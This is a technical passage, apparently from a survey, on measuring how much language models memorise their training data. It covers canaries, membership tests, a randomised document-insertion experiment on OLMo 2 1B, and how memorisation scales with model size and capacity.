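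Deduplicating only the training data also makes members and non-members differ. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rare document that occurs twice in a collection. Deduplication removes one copy if both land in the training set, but neither if both land in the validation set. Texts with duplicates are then more common among the non-members. Deduplicating the whole collection before splitting it at random avoids this, but nobody can do that for a model that has already been trained.

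Whether overlap is a fault depends on what you want to measure. A random split with overlap correctly measures the effect of leaving out one document, but it can't show whether the model has learned a confidential fact that also appears in other documents.

### Canaries

The designs that avoid these faults all randomise which texts become members. They differ in how closely the texts resemble ordinary training data and how much control over training the experimenter needs.

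A canary is an artificial text with a random part, which researchers plant in the training data. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, used the sentence "The random number is 281265017". The format allows a billion different nine-digit numbers, and any of them could have been chosen. After training, the researchers ranked all billion sentences by perplexity and calculated the canary's exposure:

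exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary)

The planted sentence ranked first, so its exposure was about 30, the maximum. The second-ranked sentence differed from it by one digit and was about 15 times less probable. If the planted sentence had ranked 1,000th, its exposure would have been about 20.

Because the number is random, a canary the model hasn't memorised is equally likely to have any rank, so the chance of an exposure of at least e by luck is 2^−e. That is one half for an exposure of 1 and about one in a thousand for an exposure of 10. Natural text has no comparable list of equally likely alternatives, so nobody can calculate this probability for an ordinary news article.

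Ranking a billion sentences takes a lot of computation, so researchers often compare the canary with a random sample. If 1% of the sampled sentences have a perplexity at least as low, the exposure is about log₂ 100, or 6.6. A sample of 1,000 can't distinguish exposures much above 10. Carlini and colleagues estimated higher values by fitting a smooth curve to the distribution of sampled perplexities and calculating how much of the area under it lay below the canary's perplexity.

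They also tested the model behind Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. A canary that occurred once among about a billion training sequences had negligible exposure. One that occurred 10,000 times reached an exposure of about 10, which placed it in roughly the top thousandth of candidates but far from first.

A high exposure doesn't mean the model will output the canary. In the number experiment, the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, although the planted number began with 2 and ranked first overall. Exposure is useful because it can detect memorisation too weak to appear in the model's output. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses it for this purpose with fine-tuned models. Scores are comparable only between canaries with the same number of candidates, because the maximum score depends on that number.

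Publishers can use canaries without the developer's help by hiding one in their own pages and keeping the alternatives private. Meeus and colleagues describe a test of this idea in which researchers planted random-looking passages of up to 100 tokens in the training data of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The reference ratio reached an AUC of 0.70 with 1,000 copies of each passage, but with 10 copies it reached 0.54, the same as a blind baseline.

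Even the 0.70 may be too favourable. The reference model came from the same Llama 2 family as the model that generated the passages, so it was unusually well suited to estimating how predictable they were. The passages also had higher perplexity than natural text and probably few near-duplicates, both of which make memorisation easier to detect. Canaries therefore give a cautious estimate of the worst case, and may overstate how much a model memorises of ordinary documents.

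### Before and after a checkpoint

Researchers can test ordinary text by using a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved partway through training. If the developers deduplicated and shuffled the data before training, the batches just after the checkpoint come from the same source as those before it. The saved model has seen the earlier texts (members) but not the later ones (non-members).

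Wang and colleagues built CheckMIABench on this idea. For the Pythia models, they used the checkpoint at step 97,000, near the end of the first pass. They drew 1,000 members at random from the steps before it and 1,000 non-members from the next 1,500 steps. Blind baselines had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505, which suggests that the two sets were alike.

The researchers then ran six published membership tests on five Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The tests included the loss, zlib and both Min-K scores, but not the reference ratio. The AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, and none was significantly above chance. Results were similar for the larger OLMo 7B, where the highest AUC was 0.521. Tests that use many reference models can do better, as a later section explains.

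These results are consistent with a small perplexity gap. Suppose that training lowers the loss on members by 0.02 nats and that the losses of different texts have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. If the losses of members and non-members are both normally distributed, the AUC of the plain loss is only 0.511. The standard error in CheckMIABench was about 0.013, so the benchmark couldn't have distinguished this from chance. An AUC of 0.511 would be two standard errors above 0.5 only with about 5,000 members and 5,000 non-members.

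The size of the gap also depends on which members are tested. The model had been trained on the average member about 48,000 steps before the test, and much of the effect may have faded by then. Members from the last few hundred steps would probably have given a larger gap, though they would be less representative of the training data.

The method requires public training data, a known training order and saved checkpoints. Developers of models such as Llama and Qwen don't publish all of these. For models with a known data cutoff, Meeus and colleagues suggest instead comparing texts published just before and just after it. They tried this on OpenLLaMA with scientific papers from February and March 2023. A blind baseline had an AUC of 0.534, much lower than the 0.69 for papers from a wider range of dates. But Das and colleagues found vocabulary differences between papers from those same two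 months, so splitting texts by date is not as good as splitting them at random.

### Estimating counterfactual memorisation

Counterfactual memorisation compares how well models predict the same text when they have and haven't trained on it, so the difficulty of the text cancels out. The direct way to estimate it is to train many models on random subsets of the data.

Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models for each of three collections, giving each model a random quarter of about two million documents. About 100 models were therefore trained on any given document and about 300 were not. The document's estimated memorisation is the difference between the two groups' average scores on it. If a document's score varies between models with a standard deviation of s, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.12 s, which is small enough to compare individual documents.

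Near-duplicates make this estimate smaller, as with the software licence in the first section. They don't bias it, because a random quarter is equally likely to contain them whether or not it contains x.

The method requires many training runs, which limits it to small models. Zhang and colleagues used models with about 112 million parameters. Their results are averages over those runs, so they describe what a given type of model tends to memorise rather than what one particular released model has memorised, as Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) point out in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*.

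Training two models takes much less compute than training hundreds. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues fine-tuned one model on each half of their data and used each model as the reference for the other. For a single text, the difference in loss is noisier than an average over hundreds of models, because it also includes accidental differences between the two models.

Lesci and colleagues avoid retraining by comparing checkpoints of a single model. They take a group of texts that the model trained on at about the same time and measure how much its loss on those texts fell from just before that point to a later checkpoint. They then subtract the fall in loss on validation texts over the same period. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

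Here is an example with invented losses:

| | Just before training on the group | Later checkpoint | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training group | 2.60 | 2.45 | 0.15 |
| Validation texts | 2.50 | 2.38 | 0.12 |

By the later checkpoint, the training group's loss had fallen by 0.03 nats more than that of the validation texts, and this difference is the estimated memorisation. Comparing the losses at that checkpoint alone would suggest no memorisation, because the training group was harder to begin with and still has the higher loss.

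The method assumes that if the model had not trained on the group, its loss on the group would have fallen as much as its loss on the validation texts. This is weaker than assuming that the two sets are equally difficult, and it can hold even if the developers deduplicated only the training data. It would fail if, for example, the group contained more code than the validation set and the model was improving faster at code. The researchers can't check the assumption directly, because they can't observe what the loss would have been without that training.

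Lesci and colleagues applied the method to about 14,300 training sequences from the Pythia models. They found statistically significant memorisation in every size of model immediately after it trained on the sequences. For many groups of sequences, the memorisation was no longer significant by the end of the first pass through the data. This fits with CheckMIABench's failure to identify members in the same family of models. Lesci and colleagues make causal claims only about groups of texts, not individual ones.

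### Random insertion

The most reliable design applies the random insertion used for canaries to ordinary documents. Before training, researchers collect a pool of documents and remove duplicates. They then randomly choose which documents to put in the training data, how many times to include each one, and when. The documents left out are non-members from the same source, so any systematic difference in loss must come from the insertion.

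Randomising the number of copies separates the effect of repetition from the tendency of widely copied texts to be easier to predict. Randomising their position in training separates forgetting from changes in the kind of data the model sees over time. A second model trained on the same data without the insertions can provide a baseline for each document, which makes the average effect much easier to measure. The OLMo 2 experiment in the next section uses this approach, as do the Hubble models in the section on repetition.

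Researchers can do the same with less compute by fine-tuning an existing model on a random half of a new collection. Meeus and colleagues recommend this for comparing membership tests, but say it is unclear how well the results carry over to pretraining, where each document is a far smaller share of the data. Random insertion into pretraining data avoids that uncertainty, but it has to be planned before training starts. It also measures memorisation only for documents like those in the pool, so an experiment with encyclopaedia articles gives little idea of how strongly the model would memorise a list of phone numbers.

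## What did a randomised experiment on OLMo 2 find?

Banaei and colleagues repeated the last stage of OLMo 2 1B's base training with thousands of documents added to the data, then compared the new model with the original, which had not seen those documents. Training on one copy of a document lowered its perplexity by about 2.2% on average.

### Why the released model could serve as the control

The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) first trained OLMo 2 1B on 4 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages, and then on another 50 billion in a stage called mid-training. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) describe the mid-training data as a smaller selection of high-quality web pages, academic papers, encyclopaedia articles, questions and answers, and mathematics. The learning rate fell linearly to zero during mid-training.

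AI2 ran this stage three times with different random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes how the software shuffles the data, so anyone with the data and the seed can reconstruct the exact order. AI2's code repository, *OLMo*, links to the settings and checkpoints of all three runs. AI2 averaged the parameters of several such runs for the larger OLMo 2 models, but according to AI2's *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B*, the 1B model comes from the single run with seed 42.

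Banaei and colleagues repeated that run from the same starting checkpoint and in the same data order, replacing only the pieces of text where they put their own documents. With AI2's run as the control, they had to train only one new model. (The weights on the model's main download page turned out to differ from the end of the seed-42 run, so the researchers took the control from that run's own checkpoints.)

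The order of the training data also affects what a model learns. Two AI2 runs with different seeds had almost the same average loss on text that neither had seen, but the difference in their loss on individual documents had a standard deviation of 0.0075 nats per token, about a third of the effect of one copy.

The researchers replaced official text instead of adding to it, because extra text would have lengthened the run and moved everything after it to a different point in the learning-rate schedule. Each of the 23,852 updates used 512 chunks of 4,096 tokens. The researchers replaced 24,081 chunks, about 0.2% of the total, with 12,414 copies of 7,814 documents. Where a document ended partway through a chunk, the official text filled the rest.

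The two runs still differed in hardware and software. For example, AI2 used 256 processors and the KTH researchers used 16, which leads to slightly different rounding. The researchers couldn't separate the effects of such differences from those of the inserted text by comparing with AI2's run alone, which is one reason they also needed held-out documents.

### Pairs and coin flips

Most of the documents came from arXiv (a repository of scientific papers), Wikipedia and Stack Exchange (a network of question-and-answer sites). Within each source, the researchers grouped documents of similar length, ranked the documents in each group by how well the starting checkpoint predicted them, and paired neighbours in the ranking. They then randomly chose one document from each pair to insert and held out the other.

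The experiment needed the coin flip as well as the matching. Das and colleagues examined a dataset of image captions whose creators had selected members and non-members that were hard to tell apart on average. Using a few unusual characters and words, they still identified 8.9% of the members at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 2.5% for the best published membership test. The coin flip leaves only chance differences within a pair, and matching makes these smaller, so the average effect is easier to measure.

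The documents also had to be new to the model, which a recent date doesn't guarantee. AI2 gives a data cutoff of December 2023, but Walsh and colleagues list a copy of Stack Exchange from September 2024 among the mid-training sources. Banaei and colleagues therefore searched all the released pretraining and mid-training data for passages of at least 40 words that also occurred in their candidate documents. They found 156 overlapping documents and replaced them before training began. Shorter overlaps and heavy paraphrases may remain.

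To calculate the effect, the researchers took two differences:

gain on a document = control's loss − new model's loss

membership effect = average over all pairs of (gain on the inserted document − gain on the held-out document)

Here is an example with invented losses, chosen to give gains close to the averages for arXiv papers:

| Document | Control's loss | New model's loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
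| Inserted | 2.400 | 2.335 | 0.065 |
| Held out | 2.410 | 2.368 | 0.042 |

The membership effect for this pair is 0.023 nats per token. Comparing the two documents under the new model alone would give 0.033, but 0.010 of that difference was already present in the control. Comparing the two models on the inserted document alone would give 0.065, but most of that gain also occurred for a document that neither model had trained on.

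The design probably makes memorisation easier to detect than usual, because every inserted document started at the beginning of a chunk and the researchers later scored it in the same 4,096-token windows. In ordinary training, a document can start anywhere in a chunk, so it may have different text in front of it.

### The effect of one copy

The main results come from 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one document in each pair inserted once. The average membership effect was 0.0221 nats per token (95% confidence interval 0.0212 to 0.0229), enough to reduce a perplexity of 10 to about 9.78. The inserted document had the larger gain in 85.4% of pairs.

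Chance does not plausibly explain the result. If insertion had no effect, each pair would be equally likely to favour either document. The researchers simulated this 100,000 times by randomly keeping or reversing the sign of each pair's difference. They never got an average as large as the real one, which was 40 standard deviations from zero.

The effect varied widely between pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.0309. If the differences followed a normal distribution with the observed mean and standard deviation, only about 76% of pairs would favour the inserted document. The actual figure of 85.4% suggests that most pairs had a small positive difference and a minority with very large differences accounted for much of the variation.

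Some of the effect carried over to another version of the same text. In a smaller experiment, the researchers inserted papers as LaTeX, the code scientists use to typeset them, and scored the held-out papers as text extracted from PDFs. This comparison failed because the control model's scores alone separated the two formats with an AUC of 0.84. When the researchers instead scored both papers in each pair in the same format, the effect on the PDF version was about 35% of the effect on the LaTeX version, with a confidence interval of 10% to 53%.

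### Domain spillover

The new model was also better than the control at predicting documents that neither had trained on. This is domain spillover, the benefit of training on similar texts.

| Source | Average gain on held-out documents (nats per token) | Tokens inserted from this source |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.0421 | 60.8 million |
| Wikipedia pages new to the model | 0.0107 | about 1.6 million |
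| Stack Exchange | 0.0066 | about 0.8 million |
| Edited versions of Wikipedia pages already in the training data | 0.0044 | about 4.0 million |

For arXiv papers, the spillover (0.0421 nats) was larger than the membership effect (0.0232 nats). An inserted paper therefore gained about 0.065 nats in total, nearly two thirds of which it would have gained even if it had been left out. Across the 4,832 main pairs, the held-out documents gained an average of 0.0243 nats. Without these documents for comparison, the researchers would have reported a membership effect about twice as large as the real one.

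About 90% of the inserted tokens came from arXiv, which probably explains why it had the most spillover. But the amount of text isn't the only factor, since the edited Wikipedia pages received more tokens than the new ones and gained less, possibly because the model had already learned most of their content. Some of the measured spillover could also come from the differences in hardware and software.

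The researchers inserted all 7,814 documents into one run, so they measured the effect of belonging to this whole collection. Inserting only one document would have caused far less spillover to obscure its effect. An exact control for a single document might therefore detect it more reliably than the results below suggest, although outsiders would not have one.

### More copies

The researchers inserted some arXiv papers several times, at different points in the run.

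| Copies | Membership effect (nats per token) | Effect per copy | Fall in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 0.023 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 0.020 | 3.9% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 0.020 | 7.7% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 0.020 | 14.7% |
| 16 | 0.3281 | 0.021 | 28.0% |
| 32 | 0.7258 | 0.023 | 51.6% |

The effect was close to proportional to the number of copies, with no sign of levelling off. A fitted power law has an exponent of 1.00, with a confidence interval of 0.96 to 1.04.

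The share of members detected at a 1% false-positive rate also rose, from 6% with one copy to 14% with two, 41% with four and 79% with eight. The improvement was limited because the variation between papers also grew with the number of copies. The average effect of eight copies was almost seven times that of one, but only 3.6 times as large relative to the variation between pairs. These detection rates are rough because there were only about 100 pairs for each number of copies from 2 to 16, so the threshold depended on the one or two highest-scoring held-out papers.

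Placing the copies close together made little difference. Four copies within a span of 1% of the run had an effect of 0.0757, compared with 0.0802 for four copies spread across the run, although the first figure comes from only 60 pairs.

One more copy also lowered the loss on Wikipedia pages that were already in the training data, by 0.0164 nats relative to a partner that was also in the training data. Four more copies lowered it by 0.0669 nats.

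### Decay during training

In the final model, documents inserted near the start of the stage had about the same effect as those inserted near the end. Earlier checkpoints show that the model still forgot a lot over tens of billions of tokens.

Banaei and colleagues compared the two runs at 24 matching checkpoints, mostly 1,000 updates apart. The membership effect was close to zero before a document's insertion, jumped at the first checkpoint after it, and then shrank. The two runs trained on the same data apart from the insertions, so the effect didn't shrink because the control run was catching up.

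| When the researchers inserted the document | Highest measured effect (nats per token) | Share left at the end | Effect left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | about 0.018 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | about 0.018 |

Early documents had a large initial effect because the learning rate was high, but thousands of later updates removed most of it. Late documents had a small initial effect, and the few small updates that followed removed little of it. With this learning-rate schedule, the differences in initial effect and later removal almost cancel out. With another schedule, early or late documents might have more effect on the final model.

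The learning rate was about 12 times as high at update 2,000 as at update 22,000, but the highest measured effect was only about four times as large for the early group as for the late one. One possible reason is that the first checkpoint came an average of 495 updates after an insertion, when the effect of early documents may already have faded considerably. The delay also means the true peaks were higher than the measured ones, so the shares in the table overstate how much of the effect survived.

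Across the stage, 68% of the measured peak remained after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000 and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. Each 1,000 updates covers about 2.1 billion tokens.

The experiment can't show how much a model retains of a document from the main pretraining stage. The learning rate there peaked at more than five times the rate at the start of mid-training, so one copy may have had a larger effect at first. But pretraining also lasted for 80 times as many tokens, which left much more time to forget. The researchers didn't have enough compute to repeat pretraining. They also studied only one model size, and models with many more parameters may forget at a different rate.

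### After post-training

Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training. For OLMo 2 1B, this started with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. It continued with direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour the better of two answers, and then two rounds of reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result.

Banaei and colleagues put both the new model and the control through this process, with the same data in the same order and the same seeds. If they had used AI2's released assistant as the control, any difference in post-training would have affected the comparison.

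| Model | Membership effect (nats per token) | Standard deviation between pairs | AUC of the reference ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| After mid-training | 0.0221 | 0.0309 | 0.767 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.0155 | 0.0239 | 0.731 |
| After preference optimisation | 0.0199 | 0.0343 | 0.708 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.0196 | 0.0355 | 0.697 |

Post-training left about 89% of the average effect in place but made individual documents harder to rank. Preference optimisation, for example, increased the average effect by 28% but increased the variation between pairs by 44%.

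Post-training also changed which documents had the largest effects. Across pairs, the effects before post-training and after reinforcement learning correlated at only 0.32. Stack Exchange posts became much harder to detect, with the AUC falling from 0.962 to 0.745, while the AUC for arXiv papers rose slightly, from 0.718 to 0.737.

### Detecting individual documents

The researchers chose the reference ratio as their main statistic before the experiment. They later added several of the analyses below, including the standardised ratio, the separate thresholds for each source, the tests of collections and the analyses of decay and post-training. These exploratory results need independent confirmation more than the average membership effect does.

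Tests without a reference model performed only slightly better than chance. The loss had an AUC of 0.519, zlib 0.517, Min-K% 0.527 and Min-K%++ 0.559. A score called surprise did best, with 0.566. It is similar to Min-K%++, but uses all the tokens and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. None of these tests detected more than 1.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, obtained higher figures for the OLMo 2 family. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. A word-count classifier could not tell the two groups apart, but the researchers did not match for difficulty and had no control model. Their best test without labelled examples was zlib, which had an AUC of 0.63 for the 1B model and an average of 0.68 over four model sizes.

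Much of that success came from sets of mathematics problems. For GSM8K, a collection of school-level problems, the better tests had an average AUC of 0.88. Memorisation probably explains some of this result, since the training data contained about six copies of each problem. For academic papers and mathematical web pages, most of which appeared about once in the training data, the averages were only 0.50 and 0.57, close to the results of Banaei and colleagues.

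Min-K% scored higher than Min-K%++ in the tests by Shi and colleagues, 0.66 to 0.56, but lower in the KTH experiment. A ranking of membership tests on one benchmark may therefore not hold on another.

A reference model improved detection in the KTH experiment, but the size of the improvement depended on how closely it resembled the control:

| Reference model | AUC | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Matched pairs needed to test a collection |
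|---|---|---|---|
| None (loss alone) | 0.519 | 1.4% | – |
| Checkpoint from before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| AI2's run with another seed | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| Exact control | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |

An outsider could download the checkpoint from before mid-training, but it is a weak reference because it lacks everything else the model learned during that stage. A run with another seed is almost as good as the exact control, but an outsider would have to repeat mid-training on the same data mixture to produce one. AI2 publishes its mixture, but most developers don't publish theirs, and an approximate copy might work less well.

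Even the exact control leaves most members undetected, because it can't remove the variation in how much training on the other documents helps the model predict each one. Combining the reference ratio with Min-K% raised the AUC to 0.816 but the detection rate only to 5.0%.

The standardised ratio worked better at low false-positive rates. It divides a document's reference ratio by the standard error of that ratio, which the researchers estimated from the variation between tokens. For example, if a short and a long document both have a ratio of 0.05, with standard errors of 0.04 and 0.004, their standardised ratios are 1.25 and 12.5. The long document scores higher because its ratio is less likely to be noise. With the exact control, standardising raised the detection rate from 3.8% to 8.8%, while the AUC rose only to 0.778. Most of the 427 members it detected were long documents, and 399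 were arXiv papers.

A single threshold for all documents makes short ones hard to detect. Held-out arXiv papers had the highest scores because of spillover, so they set the threshold that posts and encyclopaedia pages also had to exceed. With a separate threshold for each group of documents, the reference ratio detected 16.5% of members overall, but the rate varied greatly:

| Documents | Membership effect (nats per token) | AUC | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
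|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange posts | 0.0251 | 0.962 | 52.0% |
| Wikipedia pages missing from the training data | 0.0178 | 0.900 | 12.7% |
| Wikipedia pages created after the cutoff | 0.0182 | 0.874 | 8.5% |
| arXiv papers | 0.0232 | 0.718 | 5.5% |
| Opening parts of arXiv papers | 0.0264 | 0.713 | 2.8% |

Stack Exchange posts were by far the easiest to detect, even though the average effect was similar for arXiv papers. The posts are short and often formulaic, and their scores varied less. Using the standardised ratio with separate thresholds raised the overall detection rate to 31.4% and the rate for arXiv papers to 12.5%. This method requires knowing a document's source and having suitable non-members from that source.

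Scoring more of a document provided more evidence only up to a point. For arXiv papers of at least 4,096 tokens, the AUC was 0.587 using the first 16 tokens and 0.726 using the first 4,096. Scoring the rest of the paper added almost nothing. More tokens give a more precise estimate of how much the model's loss on a paper fell, but not of how much of that fall came from training on the paper itself.

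Flags are also less reliable when members are rare. With the exact control and a single threshold, fewer than 1% of flagged documents would be members if members made up 0.2% of the candidates, which is about the share of training chunks that the researchers replaced. This would rise to 17% if members made up 5% of the candidates and to 79% if they made up half.

The researchers also tried to compile lists of members in which, on average, no more than about 5% of the entries would be wrong. With the reference ratio and no separation by source, they couldn't identify any documents, even when half of the candidates were members. With the standardised ratio, they correctly identified an average of 54 of the 4,832 members and wrongly included 3 non-members. Screening each group separately increased this to 1,265 members and 36 non-members. But when only 5% of the candidates were members, even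 separate screening found only 5 members.

### Detecting a collection

It is much easier to show that a model trained on a collection of documents, because the variation between individual documents averages out. With matched pairs, one can test whether the average difference between the suspected members and their partners is greater than zero. The number of pairs needed is approximately:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² / (mean difference / standard deviation)²

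The two numbers on top correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With the exact control, the mean was 0.71 standard deviations. This makes n about 12.3, so 13 pairs are enough. The researchers checked this by repeatedly drawing 13 pairs at random from their results, and the test succeeded in 81% of the draws. With the standardised ratio, 7 pairs were enough.

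Pooling also helps when the documents aren't in pairs. Comparing the average score of 10 randomly chosen members with that of 10 non-members raised the AUC from 0.767 to 0.949, and using 20 of each raised it to 0.990. But with the checkpoint from before mid-training as the reference, groups of 10 gave an AUC of only 0.771.

Such a test can fail badly if the non-members come from a different source than the texts being tested. Banaei and colleagues compared groups of 13 arXiv papers that neither model had trained on with held-out Stack Exchange posts. The test wrongly identified the papers as members in more than 99.9% of trials. A larger collection would not solve this, because spillover raises the average gain of the whole source.

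## How do model size and the amount of training data affect the gap?

Banaei and colleagues measured the gap at only one model size. Experiments with other sizes show that larger models memorise more of the same training data, while a model of fixed size memorises less of each text as the amount of data grows. If model size and the amount of data grow in proportion, the two effects roughly cancel, at least for membership tests based on the plain loss.

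### Larger models on the same data

Much of the early evidence came from extraction tests, which check whether a model reproduces its training text. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested four GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. They gave each model the beginning of a training sequence, always took the most probable next token, and checked whether the 50 tokens it generated matched the original exactly. Each tenfold increase in model size raised the share of exact matches by 19 percentage points.

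Larger models are also better at guessing text they haven't seen, so the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which OpenAI had trained on a different collection of web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Those it completed were mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases. GPT-2's share also hardly grew with model size, so better guessing can't explain the trend.

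The researchers deliberately chose many sequences that occur often in the Pile, so the 40% is not the share of the Pile that the model had memorised. If the trend continued from 40% at 1.3 billion parameters, it would reach 100% at just under 2 trillion, so it can't continue forever.

Model size also predicts memorisation poorly when the training data differ. Carlini and colleagues tested OPT, Meta's family of models, trained on a deduplicated mixture that included only parts of the Pile. Even the 66-billion-parameter version completed fewer of the sequences than the smallest GPT-Neo model.

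In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained models with up to 13 billion parameters and found that larger models also needed fewer passes through the training data to reach a given accuracy on it. They measured accuracy as how often the model's most probable next token was correct. To study forgetting, they trained each model on a batch of new text and then returned to the ordinary data. Accuracy on the batch fell and then levelled off, at a higher level in larger models.

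That higher level could partly reflect general skill, since larger models predict more tokens correctly in any text. Lesci and colleagues subtracted the improvement on validation texts to remove this effect. Among Pythia models trained on the same data, they still found that memorisation was stronger and lasted longer in the larger ones. Their study measured changes in loss, so it gives more direct evidence about the perplexity gap than the extraction results do.

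### Predicting memorisation from smaller models

Developers would like to know what a large model will memorise before they pay to train it. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested whether smaller Pythia models could be used to predict this. They counted a sequence as memorised if a model, given 32 tokens of it, reproduced the next 32 exactly.

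The 12-billion-parameter model had memorised 95.6% of the sequences that the 70-million-parameter model had memorised, but these made up only 19.7% of all the sequences the larger model had memorised. Even the 6.9-billion-parameter model had not memorised about a fifth of the sequences that the 12-billion-parameter model had. Biderman and colleagues call memorisation "emergent" when it cannot be predicted from the behaviour of smaller models.

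If a small model memorises a sensitive text, a larger model trained on the same data will probably memorise it too. If the small model doesn't, that is weak evidence that the larger one won't. Average memorisation is easier to predict than whether a model will memorise a particular text. Lesci and colleagues found trends across model sizes stable enough to estimate the average memorisation of larger models from smaller ones. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) points out that there has been much less work on how verbatim memorisation depends on model size in fine-tuned models.

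### How much can a model store?

A model with a finite number of parameters can hold only a finite amount of information about its training data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much can language models memorize?*, estimated this limit by treating models as text compressors. If a model gives a text a probability of p, a standard coding method can use the model to store the text in about −log₂ p bits, so text that the model predicts better takes fewer bits to store.

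They define unintended memorisation as the information a model holds about a particular dataset beyond what it knows about the source that the data came from. To estimate it for a text x, they count the bits saved relative to a reference model, which stands in for general knowledge of the source:

unintended memorisation of x = log₂ p(x) − log₂ p_ref(x), or zero if this is negative

In the four-token example from the first section, training raised the probability of the text from 0.01 to 0.0288. With the earlier model as the reference, this saved log₂(2.88), or about 1.5 bits, which is the reference ratio of 0.26 nats per token multiplied by four tokens and converted to bits. The saving is never below zero because one can always compress the text with the reference model instead.

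For ordinary text, the answer depends on the choice of reference. Random strings avoid this problem. If each token is drawn independently and uniformly from the vocabulary, the ideal reference is known exactly, because it gives every token the same probability. One string also contains no information about another, so any improvement over uniform guessing must come from storing the strings themselves.

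Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-style models on increasingly large sets of 64-token strings, for a million steps each. The vocabulary had 2,048 tokens, so each token takes 11 bits to specify and each string takes 704. They then added up the bits saved. The total rose with the size of the set and then levelled off at a maximum roughly proportional to the number of parameters, about 3.6 bits per parameter.

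At that rate, a model with a million parameters could store 3.6 million bits, or about 5,100 strings of 704 bits each. If it trained on 20,000 such strings, it could store an average of only 180 bits per string.

Most of these models used 16-bit parameters, so the stored information took up less than a quarter of the memory. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the capacity only from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter. These figures are for ordinary training, and another method might fit more into the same model.

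### Why estimates of capacity differ

Other experiments also found that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters, but they measured less capacity per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested models on synthetic facts, stored as triples such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.), and found about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, applied the random-data method to small models that had to learn a random label for each input. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, used random sequences of 100 binary digits.

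| Experiment | Material | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings of 64 tokens | about 3.6 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts seen 1,000 times | about 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts seen 100 times | about 1 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | about 0.785 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random binary sequences | 0.5 to 1 |

Part of the difference comes from how often the models saw the material. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the nth most common sequence occurred 1/n as often as the most common one, so the model rarely saw many of the sequences. The loss was also still falling slowly when training ended. The counting rules differ too. Nguyen and colleagues credited a model with all 100 bits of a sequence if it predicted at least 90% of the digits correctly, and no bits below that, whereas Morris and colleagues also counted partial savings.

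*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the undisclosed sizes of models from their factual knowledge, describes 3.6 as a refinement of the earlier figure of 2. But a model may be able to complete a string without being able to use its content to answer a question, so the two figures needn't agree. It is safer to treat 3.6 as a high estimate for heavily repeated random text than as a universal constant.

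Many large models now have a mixture-of-experts design, which contains many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that in experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, a model with 32 experts used only 8.8% of its parameters at a time but stored almost as many facts as an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters. Its storage capacity was 1.3 times lower for facts seen 1,000 times and 1.5 times lower for facts seen 100 times.

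By this measure, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 8.8 billion of its 100 billion parameters at a time would hold as many facts as an ordinary model with about 67 to 77 billion parameters. Total parameters are therefore a much better guide to capacity than active parameters. It is less certain that the perplexity gap follows the same rule, because these experiments measured knowledge of heavily repeated facts.

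### Why do larger models memorise faster?

Larger models need fewer repetitions to memorise a text, and greater capacity doesn't by itself explain why. They may have less left to learn about each text because they already model language better. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the effect persists without language by training models on 100,000 random binary sequences. Larger models still memorised sequences of a given frequency sooner.

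The models also needed fewer presentations to memorise a sequence later in training, when they had already memorised many others. In the 12-layer models, a sequence that was ten times rarer, and so was memorised later, needed only about a fifth as many presentations. The speed-up followed a similar curve in models of every size, but it continued for longer in the larger ones.

To check that practice was the cause, the researchers replaced all the sequences their one-layer models were trained on with new random ones after 40,000 steps. Accuracy fell to chance, because the old sequences didn't help predict the new ones, but it then rose much faster than at the start of training. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new sequences after a single presentation.

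The speed-up seems to come from the attention layers, which gather information from earlier tokens. With practice, their outputs made sequences easier to tell apart, including ones the model had never been trained on. The feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, stored the sequences. After training on the new sequences, a model had forgotten the old ones, but restoring its old feed-forward layers recovered some of its accuracy on them. These were small models trained on binary digits, so practice may explain only part of the effect in large language models.

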